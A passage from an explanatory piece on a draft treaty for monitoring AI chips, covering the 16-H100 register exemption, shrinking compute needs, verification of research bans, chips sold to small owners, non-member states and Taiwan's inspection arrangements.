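Up to 16 H100s could stay off the register. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level it bans. The 16-H100 threshold is therefore reasonable for training with today's methods.

A limit of 16 H100s may not stay reasonable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection after two years, the limit would have to fall to fewer than two H100s. They propose restricting research into more efficient training, but that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

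Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines whether inspectors could stop people from using AI models for banned research. It concludes that checks on monitored chips would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters, and that violators might have small, secret data centres.

Small owners also affect the stock balance. If 5,000 laboratories each bought eight new chips, 40,000 chips would leave the factories and never appear at a declared site. The balance would need another entry for chips sold to small owners, or inspectors would mistake these sales for diversion. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales, so this entry would be less reliable than the others.

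#### States outside the agreement

A state that refuses to join would have no duty to declare anything. The draft treaty tries to discourage states from staying out. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could restrict their access to rented chips. This would work well against a country that imports all its hardware, but much less well against one with its own chip factories. Those factories' output would not appear in any register, so members would have to estimate it from intelligence.

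Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to join an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues point to how it handles nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A chip agreement would need a similar arrangement from the start, because inspectors who couldn't enter Taiwan's factories would have no production records for most new AI chips.
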